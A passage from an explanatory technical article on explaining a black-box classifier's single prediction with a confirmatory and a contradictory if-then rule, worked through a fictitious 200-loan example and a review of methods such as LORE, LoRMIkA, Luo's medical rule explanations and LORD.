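# Explaining a classifier's decision on one case with a confirmatory and a contradictory rule

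## The two rules and the example used throughout

A classifier is a program that assigns cases to classes. A bank may use one to predict which loan applicants will repay and which will default, and a hospital may use one to identify patients at risk of a disease. Most classifiers are now built by machine learning, in which a training procedure adjusts the program to fit many past cases whose classes are known. The resulting program is often accurate but nearly impossible to understand. A neural network, for example, may contain millions of numbers, few of which represent anything a loan officer would recognise. Researchers call such a program a black-box classifier, and they use the same term for a program whose owner keeps its workings secret.

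A program can be a black box without any learning. Fürnkranz's *Towards Deep and Interpretable Rule Learning* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, which used special hardware, brute-force search and a fairly simple way of scoring positions, with almost no machine learning. Garry Kasparov lost a crucial game to it in 1997 and demanded to see the printouts. They would not have been useful, because the calculation was far too large for a person to follow.

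A global explanation describes how a classifier treats every possible case, while a local explanation accounts for its prediction on a single case, called the instance. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018), which introduced a method named LORE, poses the local problem without assuming anything about how the black box was created. In *Factual and Counterfactual Explanations for Black-Box Decision Making*, a later account of LORE, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues explain that they work locally because the boundary between two classes can be arbitrarily complicated over the whole range of cases but has a good chance of being simple close to one instance.

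One kind of local explanation consists of two if-then rules that both apply to the instance. The confirmatory rule ends in the class that the model predicted, and the contradictory rule ends in the opposite class. A loan officer who sees both learns which facts about an applicant were associated with repayment in the past and which were associated with default.

### Bodies, heads and coverage

"If income is high and there is no previous default, then repay" is a rule. The if-part, called the body, is a list of conditions joined by "and", and the then-part, called the head, names a class. A rule covers an instance when the instance meets every condition in the body. *Efficient learning of large sets of locally optimal classification rules* (Huynh, Fürnkranz and Beck, 2023) defines covering this way for yes-or-no features. A numeric feature such as income fits this definition once it is divided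 into ranges.

Adding conditions to a rule's body can never make the rule cover more cases, since each condition can only exclude cases. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) describes the extreme, a "trivial rule" that fixes every feature at the instance's own value. Such a rule always exists, but it covers only the instance and its exact duplicates, so it is rarely worth reading.

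The two rules can now have exact definitions. Write *b* for the black box, *x* for the instance and *b(x)* for the predicted class.

- A **confirmatory rule** has a body that is true of *x* and the head *b(x)*.
- A **contradictory rule** has a body that is true of *x* and a head other than *b(x)*. With two classes this is the opposite class; with more, it is some rival class.

Many rules usually satisfy each definition, so *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) calls a rule that covers the instance merely a candidate explanation of the decision. An instance with four true yes-or-no conditions allows fifteen rule bodies, and each can take either head. Finding a good confirmatory rule and a good contradictory rule is therefore a search problem.

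Contradictory rules are easy to confuse with counterfactual rules because both end in another class, but a contradictory rule contains only conditions that the applicant already meets, while a counterfactual rule contains a condition that the applicant fails. Guidotti and colleagues illustrate counterfactual rules with a loan request from a 22-year-old clerk who has an income of 800 and no car. The black box refuses the loan, and LORE's rule for the refusal is "age at most 25, clerk, income at most 900, so deny". Its counterfactual rules lead to "grant" but require either an income above 900 or a job as an employer. They are useful because they show the clerk what would have to change.

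### Two hundred past loans

Take a lender with records of 200 past applicants, of whom 120 repaid and 80 defaulted. The numbers are fictitious and small enough to check by hand. A new applicant arrives, of whom four things are true:

- **I**: the applicant has a high income.
- **C**: the applicant's record is clean, with no previous default.
- **R**: the applicant rents.
- **J**: the applicant has been in the job for under a year.

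The lender's black-box model predicts "repay". The past applicants who share some or all of the four conditions turned out as follows.

| Conditions met | Repaid | Defaulted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (all applicants) | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| I | 70 | 20 | 90 |
| C | 95 | 35 | 130 |
| R | 40 | 45 | 85 |
| J | 22 | 30 | 52 |
| I, C | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| I, R | 26 | 10 | 36 |
| I, J | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| J, R | 6 | 14 | 20 |
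| J, C | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| I, C, R | 18 | 3 | 21 |
| I, C, J | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| J, R, I | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| J, R, C | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| I, C, R, J | 4 | 2 | 6 |

Each row counts everyone who meets its conditions, including people who also meet others, so the rows overlap. For example, the 50 people in the row for I and C are also among the 90 in the row for I. The table has no row for the pair C and R, which neither finished rule uses. The other counts imply that 32 people in that group repaid and between 20 and 30 defaulted. The columns record whether borrowers actually repaid or defaulted, and a table of the model's predictions could look different.

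Counting in this table gives three quantities.

The *base rate* of a class is its share of all examples. Here it is 120/200, or 60%, for "repay" and 80/200, or 40%, for "default".

The *coverage* of a rule is the share of all examples that satisfy its body. The head plays no part in it.

The *confidence* of a rule is the share of the covered examples that belong to the class in its head. Rajapaksha, Bergmeir and Buntine (2019) say it is also called "strength" or "precision" in their paper on *LoRMIkA*, a method that mines rules in the neighbourhood of one instance.

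In this example, the search finds the confirmatory rule "I and C, so repay" and the contradictory rule "J and R, so default."

| Rule | Covered | Coverage | Confidence | Base rate of the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I and C, so repay | 50 | 25% | 45/50 = 90% | 60% |
| J and R, so default | 20 | 10% | 14/20 = 70% | 40% |

Nine in ten past applicants with a high income and no previous default repaid, and seven in ten renters who were new to their jobs defaulted. The applicant belongs to both groups.

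A rule's confidence means little unless it is compared with the base rate. Of the ten past applicants who met J, R and C, five defaulted and five repaid. A rule from those three conditions to "default" therefore has a confidence of 50%, ten points above the 40% base rate for default. A rule from the same conditions to "repay" also has a confidence of 50%, but that is ten points below the 60% base rate for repayment. The lender would do better to ignore this rule and predict "repay" for everybody. Both finished rules beat their base rates by 30 points, but those base rates differ (60% and 40%), as do the numbers of people the rules are based on (50 and 20). Whether the two rules are equally strong depends on the measure used.

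We can also derive a counterfactual rule for the same applicant from the table by subtraction. Of the 52 people new in their job, 27 had no previous default, which leaves 25 who had one. Of those 25, 4 repaid and 21 defaulted. The rule "A previous default and J, so default" therefore has a confidence of 84%, well above the contradictory rule's 70%. It doesn't currently apply to the applicant, who has no previous default.

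### Why both rules can cover one applicant

Two rules with opposite heads can both apply to the same person, partly because each body uses only some of the applicant's features. The confirmatory rule uses income and credit history, while the contradictory rule uses job and housing. Six past applicants earned well and had clean credit records but were also renting and new in their jobs.

The two rules can also both hold because each has exceptions. The confirmatory rule is wrong about 5 of the 50 people it covers, and the contradictory rule is wrong about 6 of the 20 it covers. It is therefore true that 90% of the first group repaid and that 70% of the second group defaulted, even when some people belong to both groups. The rules would contradict each other only if they were read as having no exceptions.

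Of the six people in the overlap, four repaid and are exceptions to the contradictory rule, and two defaulted and are exceptions to the confirmatory rule. Everyone in such an overlap must be an exception to one rule or the other, since a loan has only one outcome.

Exceptions are also unavoidable for this applicant. Six past borrowers met all four conditions (I, C, R and J), so any body made from these conditions covers them, even one that uses all four. Four of the six repaid and two defaulted. Any rule for "repay" that covers the applicant is therefore wrong about at least two past borrowers, and any rule for "default" is wrong about at least four.

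Some methods forbid exceptions to a rule. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*, which explains refusals to customers, requires each rule to be consistent with a database of past decisions, meaning that no customer the rule covers may have received the opposite decision. The database includes the customer who wants the explanation. A contradictory rule would cover this customer but predict the opposite decision, which would break the requirement, so only methods that allow exceptions can produce one.

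When rules make predictions, overlap between classes is a problem because the rules can conflict. Fürnkranz describes an example covered by two rules for class x, with weights of 0.7 and 0.8, and one rule for class y, with a weight of 0.9. The heaviest rule gives y, but adding up the weights for each class gives x. CFIRE, a method that builds rules for each class out of many local explanations, resolves such conflicts by choosing the applicable rule with the highest accuracy on the training data. *Improving Compactness and Reducing Ambiguity of CFIRE Rule-Based Explanations* (2026) treats the remaining overlap as a flaw in the explanation and prunes rules that contribute little or mainly cause ambiguity. Across 2,100 rule models, pruning produced smaller and less ambiguous sets that still agreed with the black box. This is sensible for someone who wants a single clear account of the model,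 but a loan officer deciding whether to trust one prediction may want to see the rule that pruning removes.

### Where the idea comes from

Programs that justify their answers with rules are older than the black boxes that now need explaining. MYCIN, an expert system developed at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on bacterial infections using several hundred hand-written rules. When a doctor asked how it had reached a conclusion, it displayed the rules it had used. It also kept separate tallies of the evidence for and against a diagnosis before combining them. No later method for black boxes can match one advantage of MYCIN's explanations, which is that they showed the actual rules behind the conclusion. A neural network has no such rules to display, so anyone who wants to explain its decisions with rules has to obtain them from data.

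The rules come from rule learning, which Huynh and colleagues trace back to AQ, an algorithm that Ryszard Michalski published in 1969. AQ picks an example at random, looks for the best rule that covers it, removes every example that rule covers, and starts again. CN2, from 1989, did not start from an individual example but looked for the rule that explained the most examples, and most later algorithms did the same. Huynh and colleagues point out that a rule chosen for its overall performance need not be the best rule for any single example it covers. Their own algorithm, LORD, searches for the best rule for every training example. On one large dataset it produced 1.6 million rules, by Fürnkranz's count. Nobody can read that many, but each can serve as an explanation of one example. LORD looks only for rules that predict the example's own class, so it supplies only one of the two rules.

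The third source is work on local explanation. LIME, published in 2016, fits a simple weighted sum to the black box's behaviour near the instance, giving some features positive weights and others negative ones. This is already a two-sided explanation, but it treats each feature separately. Rules can also give two-sided explanations for combinations of features. Combinations matter in the loan data, where 53% of renters and 58% of people new in their job defaulted, compared with 70% of those who were both.

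Rajapaksha and colleagues came closest to the pair of rules described here. They sort rules into four types by whether the instance satisfies the body and whether the head matches the model's prediction. They call a confirmatory rule "current supporting" and a contradictory rule "current contradicting." The instance does not satisfy the bodies of the two "hypothetical" types, one of which is counterfactual rules. They compared their method, LoRMIkA, with LORE and with Anchor, which returns a single high-confidence rule for the predicted class. All three methods gave current supporting rules, but only LoRMIkA gave current contradicting ones.

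Rajapaksha and colleagues use the example of a patient whom a model predicts to be at risk of cancer. The current contradicting rules list features of the patient that are associated with *not* being at risk, and they advise doctors to try not to change those features. The rules alone don't support this advice, because they show only that some features and a prediction occur together. A doctor would need other evidence that preserving the features protects the patient.

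Terms vary between papers, and similar terms can have different meanings. *ReasonX* (2026) uses "factual" and "contrastive" rules. Its factual rule, like a confirmatory rule, covers the instance and ends in the predicted class. Its contrastive rule describes a second instance with a different class, so it is closer to a counterfactual rule than to a contradictory one.

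## Choosing the labels: true outcomes or the model's own predictions

The table of 200 past loans records who repaid and who defaulted. The lender could instead have run the black box on the same 200 applicants and recorded its prediction for each one. Every rule would still cover the same people, but its confidence could change, and a search for the best rules might return different ones.

The choice of labels also changes what the two rules mean. When the labels are true outcomes, both rules describe what happened to past borrowers, and a loan officer can weigh them for and against the prediction. The rules then offer a *justification*, since they show how far past cases support the prediction.

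When the labels are the model's own predictions, the same two rules describe the model. It predicts "repay" for most people with a high income and a clean record, and "default" for most renters who are new in their jobs, although it predicted "repay" for this applicant. These rules approximate the model's behaviour, and they would describe it just as accurately if all its predictions were wrong.

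The model's predictions are easier to get than true outcomes. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, but the black box can label anyone immediately. LORE even uses the black box to label artificial examples generated around the instance. It is safer to relabel examples that the model did not see in training, because some black boxes fit their training data almost perfectly. On that data, the predicted and true labels nearly coincide, so both lead to much the same rules.

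### A rule that is true of the data and false of the model

Suppose the model predicts "repay" for 48 of the 50 applicants covered by "I and C", and "default" for 9 of the 20 covered by "J and R". A rule's *fidelity* is the share of covered cases in which the model's prediction matches the rule's head.

| Rule | Covered | Outcome matches the head | Confidence | Prediction matches the head | Fidelity |
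|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I and C, so repay | 50 | 45 | 90% | 48 | 96% |
| J and R, so default | 20 | 14 | 70% | 9 | 45% |

The confirmatory rule holds under either set of labels. The contradictory rule fits the data but not the model's predictions. The model predicts "repay" for 11 of the 20 cases, so anyone who used the rule to guess its predictions for this group would be wrong more often than right.

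The loan table suggests how this could happen. Of the 20 new-in-job renters, 12 had a high income, a clean record or both (8 + 10 − 6), and six of those 12 repaid. The other eight had neither, and all eight defaulted. A model that hardly used job or housing, and relied almost entirely on income and credit history, could predict "default" for those eight and one other renter, for a total of nine.

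The gap between confidence and fidelity also gives a minimum number of errors by the model. When the prediction and the outcome agree, the case counts the same way towards both figures, so only cases the model got wrong can make the figures differ. The gap of 25 points for "J and R" means that the model was wrong about at least 5 of the 20 cases. For "I and C" the gap is 6 points, so the model was wrong about at least 3 of the 50. A small gap does not mean that the model made few errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

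The loan officer needs to know how often "repay" was the right prediction in each group. The model predicted "repay" for 11 of the new-in-job renters, but only six of the whole group repaid, so it was right about at most 6 of those 11. It predicted "repay" for 48 of the people with a high income and a clean record, and only five of that whole group defaulted, so it was right about at least 43. The officer should therefore take the contradictory rule as a reason to review this application by hand. The low fidelity strengthens that reason, since the model seems to miss much of the risk the rule describes. The officer should not conclude that the short job tenure counted against the applicant in the model's prediction and was outweighed by the income, because the two outcome rules give no evidence about that.

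### Why a justification is not the model's reason

Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, define justifications as good reasons for a decision and explanations as the actual reasons for it. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) makes nearly the same distinction. There, a justification shows why a decision is good but doesn't necessarily describe how anyone reached it. Freiesleben and König object to "explainers" whose only access to a model is the single prediction they are supposed to explain.

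Rules learned from true outcomes cannot explain how the model works, because the search uses only the black box's prediction, "repay", to determine which rule is confirmatory and which is contradictory. If the lender replaced its neural network with a completely different model that also predicted "repay", the officer would see the same two rules.

People, too, often justify what they did without knowing their real reasons. Freiesleben and König accept this but argue that explanations of models should meet a higher standard. A single system that both answers and justifies its answers can also use different evidence for each. *Attentive Explanations* (2016) shows this with a system that answers questions about images, writes a justification for each answer, and marks the parts of the image it used at each stage.

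Showing only a confirmatory rule also risks persuading users, because the search looks only for evidence that supports the model's decision. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) reports that users of early expert systems found a list of the system's rules inadequate as an explanation. Developers then added arguments for each decision, and researchers argued that this led to better adoption. The review warns, however, that relying heavily on justification can turn into persuasion. Adding a contradictory rule helps, but neither rule shows how the model works.

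The reply is that many users want to judge a prediction, not understand those workings. A loan officer deciding whether to accept a prediction needs to know whether similar people repaid more than which numbers inside the network were large. An experiment in *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) gives this some support. It used SHAP, a method that scores how much each feature contributed to a model's output, to pick the six most important features behind a decision. A judge then used them as evidence to predict the preferred action. The judge's accuracy rose to about 70%, which was less than with evidence chosen by agents built to argue for a decision. So the features that weigh most in a model are not always the best evidence for judging its output. Because the better evidence came from agents built to argue, the comparison also shows why the worry about persuasion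 is serious.

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, makes the reply for credit scoring. The argument borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone reached a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is the grounds on which others can accept it. Technical explanations belong to the context of discovery. Consumers often cannot connect the formulas and weights they receive to their own situation. Górski calls the result a "regulatory fiction", in which the lender complies with transparency rules on paper but the borrower learns little.

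Under EU law, however, lenders must still give a technical explanation. Article 86 of the AI Act grants a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but only where other EU law does not already do so. For consumer credit, Górski points instead to Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive. When a lender uses automated processing of personal data, that article entitles the borrower to a clear explanation that includes the logic of the processing and its effect on the decision. Rules learned from true outcomes do not supply that logic. Górski therefore wants borrowers to receive both a legal justification and a technical explanation. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) likewise treats explanation as one part of justification, which must also show why a decision is right and just.

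*The Case Against Explainability* notes that a legal reason is typically a rule or principle broader than the decision itself. "J and R, so default" has that form, unlike a confidence of 70%. But rules learned from outcomes justify a prediction only statistically. The fact that many renters in new jobs defaulted does not settle whether a lender may legally hold renting against someone.

Learning from the model's labels brings the rules closer to the model but doesn't reveal its reasons either. In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) set a very strict standard of approximation. A rule set must reproduce every recorded output of the black box and be revised whenever a new output breaks the match. They still don't claim that the rules capture the model's "true reasoning", because several rule sets can match it perfectly and use different logic. They demonstrate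 the approach on a neural network that sorts abalone, a kind of shellfish, into three age classes with 64% accuracy on validation data. A rule set that always agrees with this network also copies its mistakes, as an approximation should, so it is a poor guide to an abalone's age.

### Two medical systems that learn from past outcomes

The best-documented systems of the justifying kind come from medicine. *Automatically explaining machine learning prediction results* (Luo, 2016) completely separates prediction from explanation. A model of any complexity makes the predictions, and a separate set of rules, learned from patient histories and true diagnoses, explains them.

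Luo tested the method on type 2 diabetes, using three years of records for 9,948 patients from all 50 US states. Of these patients, 1,904 (19%) were diagnosed with the disease in the following year. The black-box model had won a public competition and combined eight boosted regression trees with four random forests. Luo trained the model and the rules on 80% of the patients and tested them on the rest. Each rule had at most four conditions, a confidence of at least 50%, and support of at least 1%, where support is the share of all patients who meet the conditions and also have the outcome.

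This produced 178,814 rules. Removing rules that added little to a more general one left 2,601. A diabetes specialist then marked which feature values could plausibly go with the disease, and removing rules with any other value left 415. Two other doctors independently judged about 98% of these clinically meaningful. At least one rule applied to 87.4% of the patients whom the black box had correctly predicted to develop diabetes, and those patients met 41.7 rules on average.

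The specialist's filter makes the rules sensible to read, but it can also hide what the black box relied on. If the black box used a medically absurd feature, the filter would have kept that feature out of the rules, and a doctor would see a sound medical reason beside a prediction that was based on the absurd feature.

Luo, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Automatically Explaining Machine Learning Prediction Results on Asthma Hospital Visits*, adapted the method to a rarer outcome. They predicted which asthma patients at Intermountain Healthcare, a large provider in Utah and Idaho, would need emergency or inpatient care for asthma in the next year. They trained the model on records from 2005 to 2016 and tested it on the 19,256 patients of 2017. Only about 4% of patients had such a visit, so a 1% support threshold would have eliminated most useful rules. The researchers replaced support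 with *commonality*, the share of people with the outcome who meet the rule's conditions. In the loan data, "J and R, so default" has a commonality of 14/80, or 17.5%. For the asthma rules, they required a commonality of only 0.2% and a confidence of at least 50%.

The black box flagged the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk. It was right about 436 of them, and the method found at least one rule for 391 of the 436, or 89.7%. These patients met 974 rules each on average, many of which differed by a single condition.

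Both headline figures measure how often a suitable rule exists, not whether the rule resembles what the black box does, and both exclude false alarms. In the asthma study, only 22.65% of flagged patients went on to have a hospital visit, so more than three in four flags were wrong. The method also looks for rules for the wrongly flagged patients, and a care manager cannot tell from the rule alone whether the flag is correct. Luo observes that explaining a given prediction is easier than making a correct one, since a single matching rule is enough. For the same reason, a matching rule is weak evidence that the prediction is correct.

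Luo and colleagues describe what they call a paradox, in which two patients meet the conditions of the same rule for a future hospital visit, but the black box correctly predicts a visit for one and no visit for the other. Only the first patient's doctor sees the rule. Luo and colleagues explain that the second patient has other features, absent from the rule, that lower the risk.

The rule cannot be the model's full reason, because both patients satisfy it but received different predictions. For the patient with the good prognosis, the display leaves out both the rule, which contradicts the prediction, and the protective features, which would belong in a confirmatory rule. Showing both rules would resolve the paradox, but the method learns rules only for the bad outcome, so it has no rule for "no visit". Luo noted in the diabetes study that patients often satisfy rules for different outcomes,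 and treated this as a difficulty for prediction. Luo and colleagues present their tool as a reminder for clinicians that does not replace judgment, and evidence against the prediction would seem useful in that role.

### Looking for a rule that agrees with the black box

In the medical systems, the black box's prediction is always the final answer, whether or not a rule supports it. In two other methods, the rules can affect the final answer.

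In *A Voting Approach for Explainable Classification with Rule Learning*, Nössig, Hell and Moser (2023) train two rule learners, FOIL and RIPPER, on true labels. They also train a black box, which they call the decider. The method handles each case in four steps.

1. If the two rule learners give the same class, the method returns it.
2. If they disagree, or one of them has no rule that the case fully satisfies, the method consults the decider and returns its class, provided that one of the rule learners also chose it.
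3. If neither did, the method looks for a rule for the decider's class that the case satisfies in part. At least 70% of the conditions must hold, and no other class may have a clearly better match.
4. If there is no such rule, the method gives no prediction.

Nössig and colleagues tried this on public datasets and on about half a million dental bill entries from a German health insurer, which needs to know what kind of service each entry describes. The table gives accuracies and, in the last column, the share of predictions backed by a rule that the case fully satisfied.

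| Data | FOIL | RIPPER | Decider | Voting | Fully backed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam e-mail | 80.65% | 90.56% | 95.44% | 94.07% | 88.38% |
| Heart disease | 73.28% | 72.95% | 81.31% | 77.70% | 88.53% |
| Dental bills | 78.65% | 85.31% | 89.90% | 89.65% | 77.08% |

Voting barely reduces accuracy on the dental bills but reduces it by nearly four points on heart disease. Of the remaining dental predictions, 21.88% had a partly satisfied rule supporting them and 1.05% had none. A partly satisfied rule does not cover the case, so it would not count as a confirmatory rule.

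These figures also show that a justified prediction can still be wrong. Voting chose the wrong class for about 10% of the dental entries, but only about 1% of entries had no rule supporting the chosen class. Roughly one entry in eleven therefore had a wrong class that a learned rule at least partly supported. Looser rules make the problem worse. When Nössig and colleagues applied the test in step 3 to rules from a decision tree, more than three different digits passed as "justified" for 70% of a set of handwritten digits, compared with 4% for RIPPER's rules. This happened because tree rules for different classes often share every condition except the last.

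Step 2 comes close to producing the pair of opposed rules, because a case can fully satisfy a FOIL rule for one class and a RIPPER rule for another. The method then uses the decider to pick one rule and discards the other, although Nössig and colleagues suggest that specialists examine such disagreements to find errors in the data.

*Rule-Based Machine Learning and Abductive Reasoning for Explainable AI* (Sasaki, 2025) proposes the Alternative Rule Model, in which people check a rule instead of the prediction. The method starts from a small set of rules that experts can read before anyone uses the system. Each rule lists the share of each class among the training examples it covers, counted from true labels. Sasaki calls such a rule verifiable because a user can repeat the count. For a new case, the method picks, from the rules that cover it, the one whose shares are closest to the black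 box's probabilities, and outputs that rule's prediction.

The method measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the black box gives class *k* the probability *p*ₖ and the rule gives it *q*ₖ, the divergence is the sum over all classes of *p*ₖ log(*p*ₖ/*q*ₖ). It is zero when the two agree exactly. Suppose the black box gives the loan applicant an 85% chance of repaying. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.85 ln(0.85/0.90) + 0.15 ln(0.15/0.10) ≈ 0.012 for "I and C", where 90% repaid, and about 0.654 for "J and R", where 30% did. The method picks "I and C". If the set also contained the rule "I, C and R", with 18 of 21 repaid (86%), the method would pick that one instead, because it selects the closest rule, not the most confident.

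To keep the set readable, Sasaki adds a fixed penalty for each rule and searches for the set with the lowest total of penalties and divergences. On 12 datasets this gave sets of fewer than 100 rules, and on all but one dataset the chosen rules agreed with more than 95% of the black box's predictions. Because the method picks a matching rule after the prediction is known, high agreement means that such a rule was nearly always available, not that each rule describes how the model treats everyone the rule covers. The method could use "J and R, so default" for the nine applicants for whom the lender's model predicts default, even though the rule's fidelity is 45%.

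Sasaki says that the chosen rule does not explain what happens inside the black box, which may rely on different features. Sasaki suggests using the rules in lending, where examiners could simplify the review of applicants with a trusted rule and spend their time on borderline ones, but leaves tests in real lending to future work. The example applicant shows a risk, because an examiner who saw only "I and C, 90% repaid", and not the contradictory rule, might approve the application without closer review.

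### Which labels suit which reader

A user deciding a case should have both rules with true outcomes as labels, because the decision depends on whether the prediction is likely to be right. It also helps to show how often the model was correct within each group, as with the 6 out of 11 above. The person affected by the decision is in a different position. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that ordinary people cannot be expected to assess a model's reliability, because this takes statistical expertise, and assigns that task to developers and the authorities that use the model.

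An auditor who wants to know how the model treats people needs model labels and a test of how well the rules match the model. Outcome rules can mislead here. Sasaki warns against using the Alternative Rule Model to look for bias, because a prediction may depend on sex or race even when the rule shown with it mentions neither. Model labels reduce this danger but do not remove it, because different rule sets can match the same model. An auditor who suspects that a feature matters should also change its value and run the model again.

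Developers learn the most by using both sets of labels and sorting rules by the gap between confidence and fidelity. "J and R" would come near the top of the lender's list, with at least five errors among 20 people. The model may lack good data on employment, or its training data may have included too few people of this kind for it to learn the pattern. Since 20 people is a small sample, the developer should check whether the gap persists in newer loans before changing the model.

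## Growing the confirmatory rule from training data

Once the lender has chosen the labels, a short search produces the confirmatory rule. The search works the same way whether the labels are true outcomes or the model's predictions. This example uses true outcomes.

1. Fix the head to the class that the black box predicted, here "repay".
2. Start with an empty body, which covers everybody.
3. List the conditions that are true of the instance, here I, C, R and J.
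4. Try adding each listed condition to the body, score the resulting rules, and keep the condition that raises the score most.
5. Repeat step 4 with the remaining conditions until none of them raises the score.
6. Try deleting each condition from the finished body. If a deletion raises the score, make the best one and try again.

Computer scientists call this a greedy search, because it takes the best single step each time and never looks further ahead.

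Every condition on the list is true of the applicant, so the finished rule will cover the applicant. This restriction excludes no confirmatory rules, because a confirmatory rule must cover the applicant, and a rule with even one false condition would not.

Using only the applicant's own values also makes the search much smaller. Suppose each applicant has 20 features with five possible values each. A learner that can use any value has 100 conditions to try at the first step and about 3.7 quadrillion possible rule bodies (6²⁰, since each feature can take one of five values or stay out of the rule). A learner limited to one applicant's values has 20 conditions to try at the first step and about a million possible bodies (2²⁰).

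### Scoring the candidates

Confidence alone is a poor score for this search. A body that covers a single past applicant who repaid has a confidence of 100%, and nobody should rely on it. The *m-estimate* deals with this by adding *m* imaginary examples to every rule, divided between the classes at the base rate. If a rule covers *p* examples of the class in its head and *n* others, and π is the base rate of that class, then

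m-estimate = (*p* + *m*π) / (*p* + *n* + *m*).

With *m* = 10 and a base rate of 60%, each rule for "repay" gets ten imaginary applicants, six of whom repaid. The body that covers one repayer now scores only (1 + 6)/(1 + 10) = 0.64. The empty body scores (120 + 6)/(200 + 10) = 0.60, which is the base rate and the score that other bodies must exceed.

| Step | Body | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
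| 1 | I | (70 + 6)/(90 + 10) | **0.76** |
| 1 | C | (95 + 6)/(130 + 10) | 0.72 |
| 1 | R | (40 + 6)/(85 + 10) | 0.48 |
| 1 | J | (22 + 6)/(52 + 10) | 0.45 |
| 2 | I, C | (45 + 6)/(50 + 10) | **0.85** |
| 2 | I, R | (26 + 6)/(36 + 10) | 0.70 |
| 2 | I, J | (10 + 6)/(14 + 10) | 0.67 |
| 3 | I, C, R | (18 + 6)/(21 + 10) | 0.77 |
| 3 | I, C, J | (6 + 6)/(9 + 10) | 0.63 |

The first step adds high income (I) to the rule's body, and the second adds a clean record (C). Both candidates at the third step score below 0.85, so the body stops growing. Deleting C would lower the score to 0.76 and deleting I would lower it to 0.72, so both conditions stay. The confirmatory rule is "I and C, so repay". A rule without exceptions would have to cover at least 17 people to score higher.

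The search can also end without adding any condition. If R and J were the only conditions available, both would score below 0.60 and the body would stay empty. The lender would then have no evidence for "repay" beyond the base rate, and should tell the loan officer so.

The choice of *m* decides how much the search cares about the size of a group. Subtracting the base rate from the m-estimate gives

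m-estimate − π = (*p* − π(*p* + *n*)) / (*p* + *n* + *m*).

The numerator is the rule's surplus, meaning the number of repayers it covers beyond the number expected from the base rate. The surplus is 16 for I, 17 for C and 15 for the two together. When *m* is small, the denominator is mostly the size of the group, so the m-estimate ranks rules almost as confidence does. When *m* is very large, the denominator is nearly the same for every rule, so the rule with the largest surplus ranks first. In the loan data, the search returns "I and C" when *m* is below 550 and C alone when it is above 550.

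Fürnkranz and Flach (2003) showed that the scores commonly used to learn rules all amount to either confidence or a weighted difference between the numbers of positive and negative examples a rule covers. A generalised m-estimate interpolates between the two.

For an explanation, *m* should probably be higher than rule learners usually set it. Janssen and Fürnkranz (2009) tuned such scores experimentally in *On the quest for optimal rule learning heuristics* and found that avoiding exceptions should weigh more than covering many examples. They suggest this is because a learner can make up for low coverage by adding more rules. A loan officer sees only one confirmatory rule, so if its body covers only three people, no later rule can make up for the low coverage.

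Other scores also penalise small groups. The Laplace correction, (*p* + 1)/(*p* + *n* + *c*) for *c* classes, is an m-estimate that uses *m* = *c* and treats all classes as equally common. *Conformal Rule-Based Multi-label Classification* (Hüllermeier, Fürnkranz and Loza Mencia, 2020) subtracts √(1/*N*) from the confidence of a rule that covers *N* examples. That gives 0.90 − 0.14 = 0.76 for "I and C", 0.67 for I alone and 0.64 for "I, C and R", so the search would end at the same rule.

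### Numeric features, ties, missing values and small groups

The loan table has only yes-or-no conditions, but a real application form contains numbers. The simplest way to handle them is to divide each numeric feature into ranges before the search and use the range that contains the applicant's value. This is fast, but badly placed ranges lose information. When Huynh and colleagues gave the rule learner RIPPER ranges instead of the original numbers, its accuracy fell on most of their datasets. With RIPPER's optimisation step switched off, its accuracy on a forest-cover dataset fell from 85.6% to 67.2%.

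*Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* takes its thresholds from the instance. An applicant with an income of 52,000 gives two conditions, "income at least 52,000" and "income at most 52,000". Both are true of the applicant, so the rule still covers them, and each numeric feature adds only two conditions to the list. However, the thresholds are arbitrary. The first condition excludes past applicants who earned 51,000, though they are probably good evidence too. A lender can also allow any lower threshold that appears in the data, but this adds more candidates to score.

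If two candidates have the same score, Huynh and colleagues prefer the rule that covers more examples of its own class. This makes sense here too, because the larger group is better evidence. If a deletion in step 6 leaves the score unchanged, the lender should take the shorter rule because it is easier to read.

In Huynh and colleagues' method, a missing value never satisfies a condition. If the applicant's income is unknown, the rule cannot include income, and a rule that does include income never covers a past applicant with no recorded income. This is safer for an explanation than letting a missing number match any condition, because it ensures that the rule uses only known facts about the applicant.

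A lender may also set a minimum coverage. With a minimum of ten people, the search could skip "I, C and J", which covers nine, and every longer body that contains those three conditions. Domingos (1996), in *Unifying Instance-Based and Rule-Based Induction*, notes that rules covering about five training examples or fewer tend to be highly error-prone. Removing them often makes a classifier worse overall, because they handle its rare cases. An explanation has a better fallback, because the lender can report that too few people are similar to an unusual applicant.

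### Lord: a separate search for every training example

The most thorough study of this kind of search is the paper by Huynh and colleagues on Lord (Locally Optimal Rules Discoverer), which is designed to avoid rules that are good overall but poor for a single example.

In the loan data, a learner built to cover as many repayments as possible might choose "C, so repay", which covers 95 of the 120 people who repaid. It would then remove all 130 people with a clean record and search the other 70 for its next rule. The people removed include the 50 who also have a high income, so the learner can never find "I and C". The applicant gets a rule with 73% confidence, although one with 90% exists.

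Lord removes no training examples. For each one, it fixes the head to the example's class and runs the greedy search described above, with one loop to add conditions and another to delete them. The deleting loop stops at two conditions because the adding loop has already scored every one-condition rule. Lord would therefore skip step 6 in the loan example. Once every example has a rule, a filter replaces each example's rule with the best rule in the whole collection that covers the example and has the right class. Lord then discards the rules that no example uses.

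A separate search for each of several million examples is practical only if counting is very fast, so Lord uses a structure called an N-list.

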